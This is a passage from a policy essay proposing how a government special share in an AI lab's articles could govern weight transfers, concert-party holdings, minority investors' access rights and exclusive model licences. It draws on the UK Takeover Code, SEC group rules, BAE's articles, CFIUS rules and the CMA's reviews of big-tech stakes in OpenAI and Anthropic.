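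The rule would need a few exceptions. Customers who use the model through the lab's own service should not need permission, because they receive only its outputs. Wholly owned subsidiaries should not need it either, provided the same rule binds them. Royal Mail's articles also exempted transactions the government had already approved in the company's strategic plan, and the articles of Post Office (2020) have a similar exemption. A lab could submit a yearly plan in the same way and get most of its routine consents at once.

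Both postal companies' articles also exempted transactions "in the ordinary course of business". A lab's articles should not include this exemption. Supplying models is a lab's ordinary business, so the lab could argue that almost any transfer of weights was exempt.

Even with these exceptions, the rule would cover many harmless deals. A lab would need consent to send a new model's weights to an outside group for safety testing, to publish a research paper describing a training method, or to give a phone maker a small model derived from a large one. It would also need consent to let a publisher's lawyers inspect its training data in a copyright suit, or to give a bank a charge over all its assets, which banks often ask for and which would include the weights. Copying weights onto rented cloud servers, which labs do constantly, might count as letting an outsider have them.

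Some of these problems have simple solutions. The articles could let the lab pledge its assets to a bank but require consent before the bank took possession of the weights. The special shareholder could issue standing permissions for named testing bodies, and for models no more capable than ones that anyone can already download. The articles could define a loss as a net fall in computing power, so that replacing old chips with new ones would not count as one.

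Research papers are harder to write a rule for, because a lab's staff may want to publish dozens a year and a few of them could be as useful to a rival as a set of weights. A deadline like Royal Mail's, with consent assumed after ten business days, would stop officials from holding up papers by not reading them. For weights, no reply should count as a refusal, as it does at Rolls-Royce. If the government missed the deadline on a factory sale, it might still persuade a court to reverse the sale, but nobody can be sure of getting back every copy of the weights.

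## When do several small investors count as one?

The 15% limit at BAE and Rolls-Royce applies to each foreign shareholder separately, so it fails if several of them cooperate. Suppose a British lab has the same limit and four foreign funds each buy 6% of its votes. If they vote the same way, their combined 24% can block any change to the lab's articles when turnout is below 96% and pass an ordinary resolution when turnout is below 48%.

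A lab's articles therefore need a rule for adding holdings together. Lawyers call investors whose holdings count as one a "concert party" and say they are "acting in concert". A narrow rule lets allies exceed the limit together, while a broad one could force unrelated investors to sell shares because they happened to agree. Drafters can choose from three models already in use: the UK Takeover Code, American securities law and BAE's articles.

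### The Takeover Code: presumptions

The Takeover Code, which the Takeover Panel enforces, governs bids for British public companies. Its general definition of a concert party covers people who cooperate, under an agreement or understanding, "to obtain or consolidate control" of a company or to defeat a bid. Control means 30% of the votes. The Panel treats a concert party as a single person, so one member's purchase can affect all of them, according to HSF Kramer's *Acting in concert under the UK Takeover Code* (2023). If the group reaches 30%, or buys more while it holds between 30% and 50%, it must make a cash offer for all the remaining shares, according to Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code*.

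An informal understanding is hard to prove, because the people who have one rarely write it down. The Panel therefore starts from relationships that it can see. The current list is in the Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2022/6* (2022), which took effect on 20 February 2023. It sets out ten kinds of relationship in which the Panel presumes that people are acting in concert "unless the contrary is established". Four matter most for a lab:

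- a company and any other company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same controller, where control means 30% of the votes or a majority of the equity;
- two companies, if one has an interest of 30% or more in the other's equity, even without votes;
- a fund and an investor whose share of the fund would meet either of those tests if the fund were a company;
- people who owned shares in a private company and still own them when it becomes a public one.

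A person and its "affiliated persons", broadly the businesses it dominates, always count together. Everyone else on the list can try to persuade the Panel that they act separately (A&O Shearman, *UK Takeover Panel extends concert party rules to funds and their investors*).

The main change in 2023 concerned groups of companies. The Panel raised the threshold for presuming cooperation from a 20% stake to 30%, to match the Code's definition of control, according to Baker McKenzie's *Takeover Panel confirms changes to acting in concert definition*. In 2026, the Panel consulted on a further amendment to one of the notes on acting in concert, as part of a package that Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Takeover Panel consultation miscellaneous Code amendments* (2026) called "housekeeping".

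The 30% test works differently for voting rights and economic rights. Suppose a state owns 40% of a holding company, which owns 40% of a fund. If those stakes carry votes, the state controls the holding company and the holding company controls the fund, so the Panel presumes that all three act together. If the stakes carry only economic rights, the Panel multiplies them, so the state's interest in the fund is 16% and the Panel does not presume that the state and the fund act together.

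Investors rebut a presumption by showing who decides how to vote. A company can normally separate itself from its pension scheme, for example, if an independent manager has complete discretion over the scheme's dealing, voting and response to bids. When a member of a large organisation takes 10% or less of a consortium formed to make a bid, the Panel will normally leave the rest of the organisation out of the concert party if it is satisfied that the two are independent. A lab could sensibly ask investors for this kind of evidence, because a mandate or a voting policy is easier to check than a denial that they are acting together.

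### American law: proof of a group

Sections 13(d) and 13(g) of the Securities Exchange Act require an investor to report publicly when it holds more than 5% of a class of a public company's voting shares, but they do not limit ownership. If several investors form a "group", the law treats them as one person and adds up their shares. Cleary Gottlieb (2026) defines a group as two or more persons who agree to act together in acquiring, holding, voting or disposing of shares, and notes that they need neither a written agreement nor an intention to form a group.

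No relationship between investors creates a presumption here that they are a group, so the regulator, or whoever sues, must prove it from the facts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to clarify what counts as a group in *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023). Under its guidance, concerted action can be enough to form a group, even without an express agreement. Neither similar behaviour nor a conversation between shareholders is conclusive by itself.

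According to the SEC staff's published answers (SEC 2017, last updated November 2026), shareholders form a group if they jointly hire an adviser to make a company drop a share offering, or if they agree to vote for each other's board candidates. The group then counts as holding all their shares, but an individual member doesn't count as owning the others' shares unless it can direct their votes.

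The staff's changes of February 2025 concerned when an investor is passive enough to use the shorter of the two reporting forms, and left the test for a group unchanged. An investor can lose the right to use that form by pressing managers to change a policy under threat of voting against their directors. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest index-fund managers, suspended their meetings with companies after the announcement and resumed them within weeks, according to *Both Vanguard and BlackRock Resume Engagements Following Corp Fin Guidance* (2025).

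American law also measures ownership more narrowly. An investor can sign a total return swap, in which a bank pays the investor any gains on some shares and the investor covers any losses. In answers added in July 2026, the SEC's staff wrote that an ordinary cash-settled swap doesn't make the investor an owner of the shares, unless the investor uses it to direct the bank's votes or to arrange to buy the shares. The Takeover Code counts the same swap as an interest in the shares. The British approach would be better for a lab that wanted early warning of a foreign state's plans.

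### BAE's articles: mutual expectations

Article 33(G)(ii) of BAE Systems' articles of association counts investors' holdings together without defining a group. A party to an agreement has an "Interest" in the other parties' shares if the agreement lets that party control, influence or take part in the use of the rights those shares carry, including the right to keep or sell them. Two foreigners with 10% each and a voting agreement would therefore each have an interest in 20%, and both would breach the 15% limit.

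Informal agreements also count, and their terms can include "expectations", but an agreement that is not legally binding counts only if the undertakings, expectations or understandings are mutual. If two fund managers tell each other that they will oppose the new chairman, and each relies on the other to do so, their understanding is probably mutual. A third manager who reads about their plan in a newspaper and votes the same way has no mutual understanding with them, because they expected nothing from her.

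Unlike the Takeover Code's general definition, BAE's test applies whether or not the parties want control of the company, so a pact to defeat a single resolution is enough. Under the Code's wording, four funds that cooperated to hold 24% could argue that they never sought control, because control starts at 30%. If a lab copied the general definition and attached it to a 15% limit, investors could use the same argument.

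Under BAE's articles, the directors may presume that nobody is in breach unless one of them has reason to believe otherwise. But if they make reasonable enquiries and still cannot determine whether someone has an interest in certain shares, that person "shall be deemed to have such an Interest". This rule is useful against a foreign fund that no British court can compel to answer, because the fund's silence counts against it.

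Under Article 33, the directors decide when to start an enquiry, and the minister who holds the special share cannot order one. The articles also protect directors from liability if they wrongly fail to treat a share as foreign-held, unless a director had reason to believe that the classification was wrong. At a lab that depends on a few investors for its next funding round, the directors may prefer not to start an enquiry. The special shareholder should be able to require one.

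### Index funds and funding rounds

Index funds are the usual example of investors who look coordinated but aren't. Three index managers might each hold 7% of a listed lab and vote the same way on most resolutions because they follow similar published policies. None of the three definitions would combine their stakes on that basis alone. A presumption based on similar voting would combine them, and if the managers were foreign, their total of 21% would breach a 15% limit.

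American investors already complain that it is unclear when they count as a group. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026) describes an index manager that independently agrees with an activist's criticism of a director and, like the activist, votes against that director. The Committee fears that a regulator could later treat the matching votes as evidence of a group. It claims that managers now listen to activists without replying, and it wants the SEC to require evidence of an actual agreement.

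The letter gives no figures for how much conversation has stopped, and much of its support comes from comments that investors and lawyers sent to the SEC before the guidance appeared. Its proposal would also suit a disclosure law better than an ownership limit, because a group the SEC misses means the market learns something late, while a group a lab misses may give a foreign state a blocking vote. Still, the letter is right that investors need to know in advance which conduct is safe, and a lab's articles could provide that voting alike and exchanging opinions do not by themselves make investors a concert party.

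Funding rounds are harder to judge because the investors do cooperate. Suppose five foreign investors each buy 4% of a lab in one round. They share a lawyer, one of them leads the negotiations, and all promise the lab not to sell for a year. In November 2026 the SEC staff advised that such cooperation doesn't by itself make investors a group if each one decides independently whether to take part, signs for itself and gains no rights against the others.

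The last condition matters under BAE's wording too. If the five promise each other not to sell, each gains a right over the others' shares, so each has an interest in 20%. Start-up investors also commonly agree to vote for each other's nominees for director, which would count them together under both the American definition and BAE's.

If a British lab copied the Takeover Code's list of presumptions into its articles, the presumption about private companies would treat all its early shareholders as one concert party on the day it went public. Foreigners among them who together held more than 15% would breach the limit at once, even if they had never met. Under the Code, the Takeover Panel can hear evidence and exclude shareholders who are unconnected. A lab would need someone to do the same before listing, or it should leave that presumption out.

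### Who owns the labs

The table gives examples of stakes in four labs. The figures come from the companies' announcements, except Google's, which The New York Times found in court filings. Later funding rounds have changed some of these stakes.

| Lab | Investor | Stake | Date | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% | October 2025 | Supplier; also invests in Anthropic |
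| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | October 2025 | The non-profit that controls OpenAI |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 11% | December 2025 | Partner in building data centres |
| Anthropic | Google | 14% | March 2025 | Supplier; owns a rival lab |
| Anthropic | Amazon | $8 billion invested, no percentage | November 2024 | Supplier; also invests in OpenAI |
| Anthropic | GIC and Temasek | Not disclosed | February 2026 | Same state: Singapore owns both |
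| Anthropic | MGX | Not disclosed | February 2026 | Abu Dhabi fund; has also invested in OpenAI and xAI |
| xAI | Qatar Investment Authority | Not disclosed | January 2026 | State fund; also invests in Anthropic |
| xAI | Nvidia | Not disclosed | January 2026 | Supplier; also invests in OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Mistral | ASML | About 11% | September 2025 | Industrial partner |

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so outsiders who invested in xAI now have their interest through SpaceX.

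Several investors hold stakes in more than one lab, but rules on acting in concert apply to one company at a time, so a state fund with 6% of each of four labs counts as a 6% holder in each. An article in a single lab's constitution can do little about this, though it could require large investors to report their stakes in competitors.

Google and Amazon, which both sell computing power to Anthropic and own part of it, are not concert parties either, because a shared interest in the lab's success is not an understanding about how to vote. Their influence depends more on their contracts and the rights attached to their shares than on any combined shareholding calculated under the articles.

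Singapore's two state-owned investors are the clearest real example of separate funds with the same owner. A government drafting a special share would have to decide whether to count them as one investor, even if each chose its investments independently.

### Four funds at 6% each

Return to the four foreign funds, and assume that they come from one state. The result depends on which definition the lab has borrowed and on how the state has arranged its holdings. Three arrangements are worth comparing:

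- **State-run:** the state owns all four funds and can tell them how to vote.
- **Outsourced:** the state owns the money, but four independent managers have full discretion over buying, selling and voting.
- **Part-owned:** the state owns 29% of each fund, a state bank lent all four the money for the shares, and they back the same person for a seat on the lab's board. Nobody has found an agreement between them.

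| Arrangement | Takeover Code | American law | BAE's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run | One holder, 24% | One holder, 24% | One holder, 24% |
| Outsourced | Four holders, 6% each | One holder, 24%, if the state can take back the votes within 60 days | Probably one holder, 24% |
| Part-owned | Four holders, unless someone proves cooperation to gain control | Four holders, unless the facts prove a group | Four holders, unless they have a mutual understanding or the directors cannot find out |

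The state-run funds are the easiest to count as one investor. The Takeover Code's presumption about companies with the same controller extends to any "legal or natural person", which seems wide enough to include a state, though the funds might still argue that their boards act independently. New Law Journal (2022) reported that a joint working party of two British law societies had asked the Panel for guidance because it was unclear how far the presumption applies to state-owned businesses. American law also adds the funds' holdings together, because the state has power over the votes and so counts as owning the shares for reporting purposes. Under BAE's articles, the state counts as holding its funds' votes, as any foreign parent company would.

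The definitions treat the outsourced funds differently. The Takeover Panel normally ignores a client's interest if an independent manager has absolute discretion, so it would count the four managers separately. The SEC staff treat the client as still owning the shares if it can cancel the manager's authority and recover its power over them within 60 days. The American rule suits a lab better, because a state that never instructs its managers in ordinary years could recall the votes before an important meeting. BAE's wording probably gives the same result, since a right to recall votes looks like a right to control them, and the article disregards restrictions on such rights.

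The part-owned funds fall outside every definition unless somebody finds more evidence. The state has stopped just short of the Takeover Code's 30% test. Under American law, the shared loan and the shared candidate would help to prove that the funds were a group but might not be enough. BAE's directors could count the funds together if they made enquiries and could not establish the truth. If the funds gave convincing answers, the directors would have no grounds to do so.

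The legal consequences outside the lab's articles would also be mild. With 24%, the state-run funds would not have to bid for the company under the Takeover Code. American law would only require disclosure. If the funds held 4% each, and 16% together, they would not have to report anything unless they were a group or had one owner. Under BAE's articles, by contrast, the directors would have to order the funds to sell shares carrying at least 9% of the votes, normally within 21 days. If the funds refused, the company would sell the shares itself. A lab can therefore borrow another system's definition, but it needs its own limit and remedy.

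### Which presumptions to add

Three extra presumptions could catch the part-owned funds, and each would also catch investors who pose no threat.

The articles could presume that funds act together if the same state owns more than a set share of each. A 25% threshold would catch the part-owned funds, but the state could avoid it by reducing its stakes to 24%. A 10% threshold would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover many private venture funds, because sovereign funds often supply part of their money. A Californian venture firm could then be grouped with a Gulf state's own funds. Separate public pension funds from one country would also count together, but this would seldom matter because their combined stakes would usually be below 15%.

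**A common lender.** This presumption would count investors as one if they borrowed from the same lender to buy their shares. Without an exception, it would also cover strangers who used the same large bank. The articles could apply it only when the lender is a foreign state or a business that a foreign state controls, which would still cover the state bank in the example.

Investors who back the same board candidate may be hiding an alliance, but venture investors often do this openly. One partner from the lead investor often represents everyone who bought shares in a round. If these investors were presumed to be acting together, an ordinary funding round could leave a lab with a group that counts as a single 20% foreign holder.

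The ownership presumption is the strongest of these, and 25% is a reasonable starting threshold. Funds in which the same state owns more than that would count as one holder until they showed the special shareholder that the state could not direct or recall their votes. A shared nominee or a loan from a state bank is weaker evidence, so either alone should only oblige the investors to report the connection. If both were present, as they are for the part-owned funds, the articles could presume cooperation even when the state owned less than 25%. That would stop a state from avoiding the presumption simply by reducing its stakes, and it would not affect most venture rounds, because they involve no state lender.

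The articles also need a rule for while the investors are arguing their case. Under BAE's articles, shares lose their votes only once the directors have ordered a sale, so a group could vote at a crucial meeting while the directors were still making enquiries. A lab could suspend the votes above 15% from the day the presumption applied and restore them if the investors proved they were independent. An innocent investor would lose some votes for a few weeks, but it would not have to sell its shares because of a mistake.

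## Should a minority stake without control need consent?

Ownership limits and concert-party rules are based on votes, so neither would stop a foreign fund from buying 3% of a lab and sending someone to sit in on its board meetings. The fund would have almost no power at shareholder meetings, but it might learn when the next model was due, how the lab had trained it and where the lab's security was weak. American law has covered stakes like this since 2018, and its approach is the best starting point for a lab's articles.

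### What American law counts as control

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. Before the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of 2018, CFIUS could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business.

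The CFIUS rule *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control broadly, as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a company, whether or not anyone uses that power. It can come from votes, board seats, contracts, cooperation with other investors or a special share. CFIUS might therefore treat a foreign government with a special share in an American lab as controlling that lab.

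The rule names ten kinds of important matter. They include the sale or pledge of the company's main assets, "tangible or intangible", the closure or relocation of research facilities, major contracts, the handling of secret technical information, and the hiring or dismissal of staff who have access to sensitive technology. The rule also gives examples of how CFIUS would judge particular investors:

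| Foreign investor's stake | What else the investor has | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | The right to end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven directors, plus standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | A binding promise to stay passive, plus two standard protections | No |

The standard protections include vetoes over the sale of substantially all the company's assets and over contracts with the majority owner. These vetoes don't amount to control by themselves, because they protect an investor's money without giving the investor much say in how the company runs. Other vetoes can amount to control, even for an investor with a 9% stake.

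### Covered investments

Before FIRRMA, CFIUS could not have reviewed the purchase by the 13% investor, although that investor would have had a director in every board meeting. FIRRMA added a category that the regulations call a "covered investment". According to the text on FindLaw, this is a foreign investment that does not give control but gives the investor any one of three things:

- access to important technical information that the company has not published;
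- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone for either;
- a part in certain major decisions, other than by voting its shares.

A pilot rule of October 2018, which CustomsMobile reproduces, limited the decisions to those about the use, development, acquisition or release of critical technology. The full rules, which took effect in February 2020, added decisions about critical infrastructure and sensitive personal data, according to the Federal Register. The rules set no minimum stake, so they cover a 0.5% investor with an observer at board meetings.

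The company must be a "TID U.S. business", one that deals in critical technology, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Critical technology mostly means items on the export-control lists, so the status of model weights is uncertain. The Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its list in January 2025, then announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A lab with a popular chatbot might still qualify because of its users' personal data. But the rules on technical information cover only what relates to critical technology or infrastructure, so an investor could perhaps see a lab's training methods without making a covered investment. A lab's articles should name the information they protect instead of relying on an export list.

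"Excepted investors" are one of two groups that get easier treatment. They qualify by having close enough ties to a short list of friendly countries, which has included Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their non-controlling stakes are not covered investments, but CFIUS can still review a deal that gives them control.

The other group is foreigners who invest through a fund. eCFR gives the example of a foreign limited partner (an investor that puts money into a fund but doesn't run it) with a seat on the fund's advisory board. The partner's indirect stake in a company is not a covered investment if the advisory board cannot control the fund's investments and the partner gets no technical information, board rights or part in decisions at the company. This is more lenient toward venture funds with foreign state money than the ownership presumptions discussed earlier.

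### Who must file

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, with two main exceptions. Under one, an investor must file if the company's critical technology would need an American licence for export to that investor. The rule in the eCFR covers deals that give control, covered investments and some changes in an existing investor's rights. Whether an investor must file can therefore depend on its country, even when the stake and rights are the same.

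The other exception applies when a foreign investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID business and a foreign government holds a substantial interest in that investor. The thresholds are 25% of the votes in the company and 49% of the votes in the investor. A state-owned fund with 3% of a lab and an observer seat would fall well below the 25% threshold, so it would not have to report the investment unless the export test applied.

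CFIUS assessed 347 filings in 2025, made up of 207 full notices and 140 shorter declarations. At least 51 of the declarations were mandatory. Of all the cases, 166 involved companies working on critical technology. The committee imposed conditions or other measures in connection with 25 of the notices, about 12%. The annual report doesn't count covered investments separately, so it doesn't show how often CFIUS reviews small stakes with access rights or objects to them.

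CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody has reported. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible ones, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Its power to call in a deal never expires, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). But once CFIUS clears a deal, it normally cannot reopen it unless someone misled the committee or broke the conditions.

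Recent changes have mostly aimed to speed up reviews for trusted investors. The America First Investment Policy of February 2025 welcomed passive foreign stakes that bring no governance rights and no access to unpublished technology. The Treasury then launched a Known Investor pilot, in which CFIUS collects detailed information from investors before they propose a deal (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025*). CFIUS still gives no advisory opinions, even on whether it has the power to review a deal (Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal*).

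American law has a larger gap for AI labs because it covers only foreign investors. CFIUS therefore has no authority over Microsoft's stake in OpenAI or Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, which are among the most important in the industry.

### How Britain judged three stakes

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at all three, because merger law applies whatever the buyer's nationality. It can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, meaning its market behaviour and strategic direction. The two higher levels of control are de facto control, which is the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest. A veto over important decisions would usually count as material influence in Britain, but it can count as control under the American rule.

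**Microsoft and OpenAI.** The CMA opened this case in December 2023, after Microsoft had helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive four days after the board dismissed him. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not gained control (*Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). Microsoft could not appoint a director, and its votes mostly covered the usual investor protections. Its influence came instead from having invested over $13 billion, supplying OpenAI's computing power and holding rights over OpenAI's technology.

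There was also good evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. OpenAI's board told Microsoft about Altman's dismissal less than an hour before announcing it. OpenAI later raised billions of dollars from other investors, and in January 2025 Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power.

The CMA could not review the influence Microsoft gained over OpenAI in 2019 because too much time had passed. It normally has four months to review a completed merger, counted from completion or from when the important facts become known, whichever is later. In 2019 it had seen no reason to investigate, since OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. By the time OpenAI had become important, the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since moved from influence to control. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* notes that the inquiry took 15 months, mainly to decide whether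 the CMA had jurisdiction, and that the terms of the partnership changed during that time.

Amazon had the right to be consulted on significant business issues, to advise Anthropic on them, and to hear first about a possible change of control so that it could make a counteroffer (the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*). The CMA thought that consultation rights could, in principle, contribute to material influence. But it did not decide whether Amazon's had done so, because Anthropic's British turnover was not above £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25% of any relevant market, according to Competition Intelligence (2024). Those tests measure commercial size in Britain, which has little to do with how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands.

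In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation either (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024). This time it did consider influence, and found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Court filings later showed that Google's 14% stake came with no voting rights, board seat or board observer seat.

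### A trigger based on rights

A lab's articles could adopt the American list of rights but, like the British rules, apply it to investors of any nationality. In plain words, the clause might read as follows.

*The lab may not give an investor any of the following without the special shareholder's prior written consent, however small the investor's stake and whether or not the arrangement is legally binding:*

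- unpublished technical information about the lab's models, training methods or security;
- a place on the board or one of its committees, as a member or observer, or the right to nominate someone;
- a say, other than by voting shares, in what the lab trains, releases, licenses or protects;
- a veto over any of the ten matters in the CFIUS definition of control, apart from the standard minority protections.

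The clause should apply every time an investor's rights grow. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreements in 2021 and 2023 and changed important terms in 2025, and a test that applied only when Microsoft bought shares could have missed some of those changes. The clause also needs to cover the boards of any company or charity that controls the lab. The observer seat Microsoft got in December 2023 was at the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, while Microsoft's money was in the business the non-profit controlled. "Investor" should include lenders and anyone who has agreed to invest later, because otherwise a fund could take an observer seat first and buy its shares afterwards.

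Applying the clause to domestic investors would be a lot of work, because venture capital firms often ask for a board seat when they lead a funding round. The special shareholder could approve such firms in advance, much as CFIUS is trying to do with known investors, on condition that their directors don't pass technical information to the firms' own backers. It should also give advance rulings, which CFIUS refuses to do, so that an investor could find out before signing whether a proposed information clause needed consent.

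The speed of review also matters. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 67% of distinct cases within its initial period (30 days for a declaration, 45 for a notice). Those figures exclude days when Congress had not funded the government, and such lapses paused the deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total. A delay that long could be serious for a lab trying to close a funding round, so the articles should name a deputy who can make decisions if the special shareholder's office closes.

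### Testing it on two investors

In the first test case, a foreign state fund buys 3% of a lab's votes and gets an observer seat. In the second, a foreign fund buys 20% and gets no rights beyond those of any other shareholder. The table also includes a version of the second case in which the 20% carries no votes, and it assumes that the lab is a TID business.

| Investor | 15% limit on foreign votes, as at BAE | CFIUS control | Covered investment | Rights-based clause |
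|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% with an observer seat | Within the limit | No | Yes | Consent needed |
| 20% with votes, no other rights | Over the limit | Possibly | No, unless it gives access | No consent needed |
| 20% without votes or other rights | Within the limit | No | No | No consent needed |

The 3% fund shows that the size of a stake is a poor guide to whether it should need consent. An observer cannot vote but can usually read board papers, which often describe training budgets, launch dates, test results and security failures. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation, 3% would cost nearly $26 billion, so a lab might find it hard to refuse the fund a seat. Under the clause, the special shareholder could approve the investment but refuse the observer seat.

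The 20% fund is harder to judge. If its shares carry votes, it could block a change to a British lab's articles whenever turnout was below 80%. The 20% investor in the official example had promised to stay passive, so CFIUS might even decide that this fund had control if the other shareholders were scattered and rarely voted. The rights-based clause would not cover this because it deliberately excludes voting. A lab therefore needs a cap on votes to cover investors who could influence its decisions, as well as the rights-based clause to cover those who could get access to its information.

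If the 20% stake carries no votes, neither rule applies. I think that is mostly right because the fund knows only what other shareholders know, but the lab may still come to depend on its money.

### Informal access

One objection is that investors don't need formal rights to influence a lab. A clause about board seats won't stop a major investor from phoning the head of research to ask how training is going. The CMA found from internal documents that Microsoft had regular contact with OpenAI's senior management, although it had no seat on the board for most of the partnership. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, and the CMA still found a high degree of influence eight months later.

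But the proposed clause covers the information itself as well as the right to ask for it, so the lab could not give an investor unpublished technical information by any route, including a telephone call. Enforcing this should be practical, because CFIUS already imposes similar duties. Its agreements with companies have restricted communications between the business and its foreign investor, required government approval before foreign visitors arrive, and brought in security officers and outside auditors. A lab could keep a record of technical meetings with its large investors and let an auditor check it.

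Some investors have a good reason to receive technical information. For example, a cloud company that runs a lab's models on its own chips has to know a fair amount about those models. The special shareholder could approve the supply contract but limit the information to the engineers who need it, and keep it from the people who manage the investment or build a competing model.

An investor can have influence without information, which is a harder problem that no list of rights solves. A chief executive who needs another $10 billion next year will care what the largest investor thinks, even if that investor never asks for anything. The CMA treats this kind of financial dependence as a possible source of influence or control, but it needed 15 months and a large number of internal documents to assess it in one case. A special shareholder could hardly do that for every funding round. It would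 be more practical to require the lab to report any investor that supplies more than, say, a quarter of its new money or computing power in a year. The special shareholder could then look more closely at any new rights the lab wanted to give that investor.

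## Is an exclusive model licence a disposal?

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% after OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025 to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models, which runs through 2032, was not reduced. Under a limit on shareholdings, Microsoft would seem less of a concern as its stake fell, although it could do as much with the technology as before.

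A licence is permission to do something that the owner of a technology could otherwise forbid. The owner still owns the technology, so formally it has sold nothing. That distinction matters when a company lets someone use a factory for ten years, because the company gets the factory back. But when a lab sends a licensee a copy of its weights, it has to rely on the licensee's promise that it deleted them at the end of the term.

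### Terms that bring a licence close to a sale

How close a licence comes to a sale depends mainly on seven terms.

| Term | Close to ordinary customer access | Close to a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The lab runs the model and sends back answers | The licensee receives the weights |
| Modification | The licensee may only use the model as it is | The licensee may train it further and keep the result |
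| Exclusivity | The lab may license anyone else | The lab may license nobody else, or may not even use the model itself |
| Length | The lab can cancel at short notice | The licence is perpetual and the lab cannot cancel it |
| Sublicensing | Forbidden | The licensee may pass its rights to others |
| Future models | One named model | Every model the lab trains during the term |
| Know-how support | A manual and a help desk | The lab's engineers teach the licensee's engineers how they trained the model |

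Delivery of the weights matters most because the lab cannot reverse it. While the weights stay on the lab's own machines, even a licensee with broad rights depends on the lab to honour them, and a government could press the lab to stop providing access. Once the licensee has a copy, the other licence terms work only if the licensee obeys them.

Know-how support affects whether the licensee can build the next model itself. If the licence covers future models, the licensee does not need to build its own as long as the lab keeps developing them. Sublicensing lets the licensee choose further recipients, whom the lab and the government may not have vetted.

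Exclusivity limits who else may have the technology and has little to do with what the licensee can do, yet it is the term lawyers most often use to tell a licence from a transfer. Ten non-exclusive licences that each include the weights would spread a model much further than one exclusive licence.

An exclusive licence can also stop a lab from supplying its own government on the terms the government needs. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that it could now offer its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, to American national-security customers on any company's cloud. Microsoft's exclusive rights had previously prevented this.

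### What Microsoft obtained

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, OpenAI had publicly defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a person.

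In September 2020 Microsoft announced that it would exclusively license GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. OpenAI said its other customers would keep their access through the API. So the licence was exclusive in that no other company got the same rights, but OpenAI could go on using the model and selling access to it.

For the next five years the licence had an unusual limit. It covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might do so early in order to end or change its rights. The agreement of October 2025 gave the decision to verify such a declaration to an independent panel of experts and spelled out what Microsoft could use:

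| What Microsoft may use | Until when |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and products, including any built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Confidential research methods, and models meant only for research or internal use | Through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that comes sooner |
| Consumer hardware | Never |

OpenAI's definition of research methods excludes model architecture, model weights, and the code for running and adapting a model, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. The shorter limit on rights to research methods therefore doesn't apply to the weights of released models. It does apply to models that OpenAI trains but doesn't release, so if OpenAI stopped releasing its best models, Microsoft's rights to them would end earlier.

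The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own or with others. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power. OpenAI described those limits as far larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would not have stopped Microsoft from training a model as large as any that existed.

The companies changed the terms again within six months. In February 2026 they said the AGI clause's definition and process were unchanged, but in April they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress (Willison 2026). Under the April statement (Microsoft 2026), the licence for models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. The statement doesn't mention research methods, so the October terms for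 those presumably still hold.

Ending exclusivity let OpenAI offer its models on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft had reportedly considered suing over a $50 billion cloud agreement between OpenAI and Amazon (Quartz, 2026). That dispute was about which companies could sell OpenAI's models, not about Microsoft's own right to use them.

The AGI clause was the closest these contracts came to a capability-based safeguard, because it would have kept Microsoft from getting OpenAI's most powerful systems. The two companies were able to end it by agreeing to new terms, whereas a consent right in the articles would stay in force until the government gave it up.

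### If the two parted

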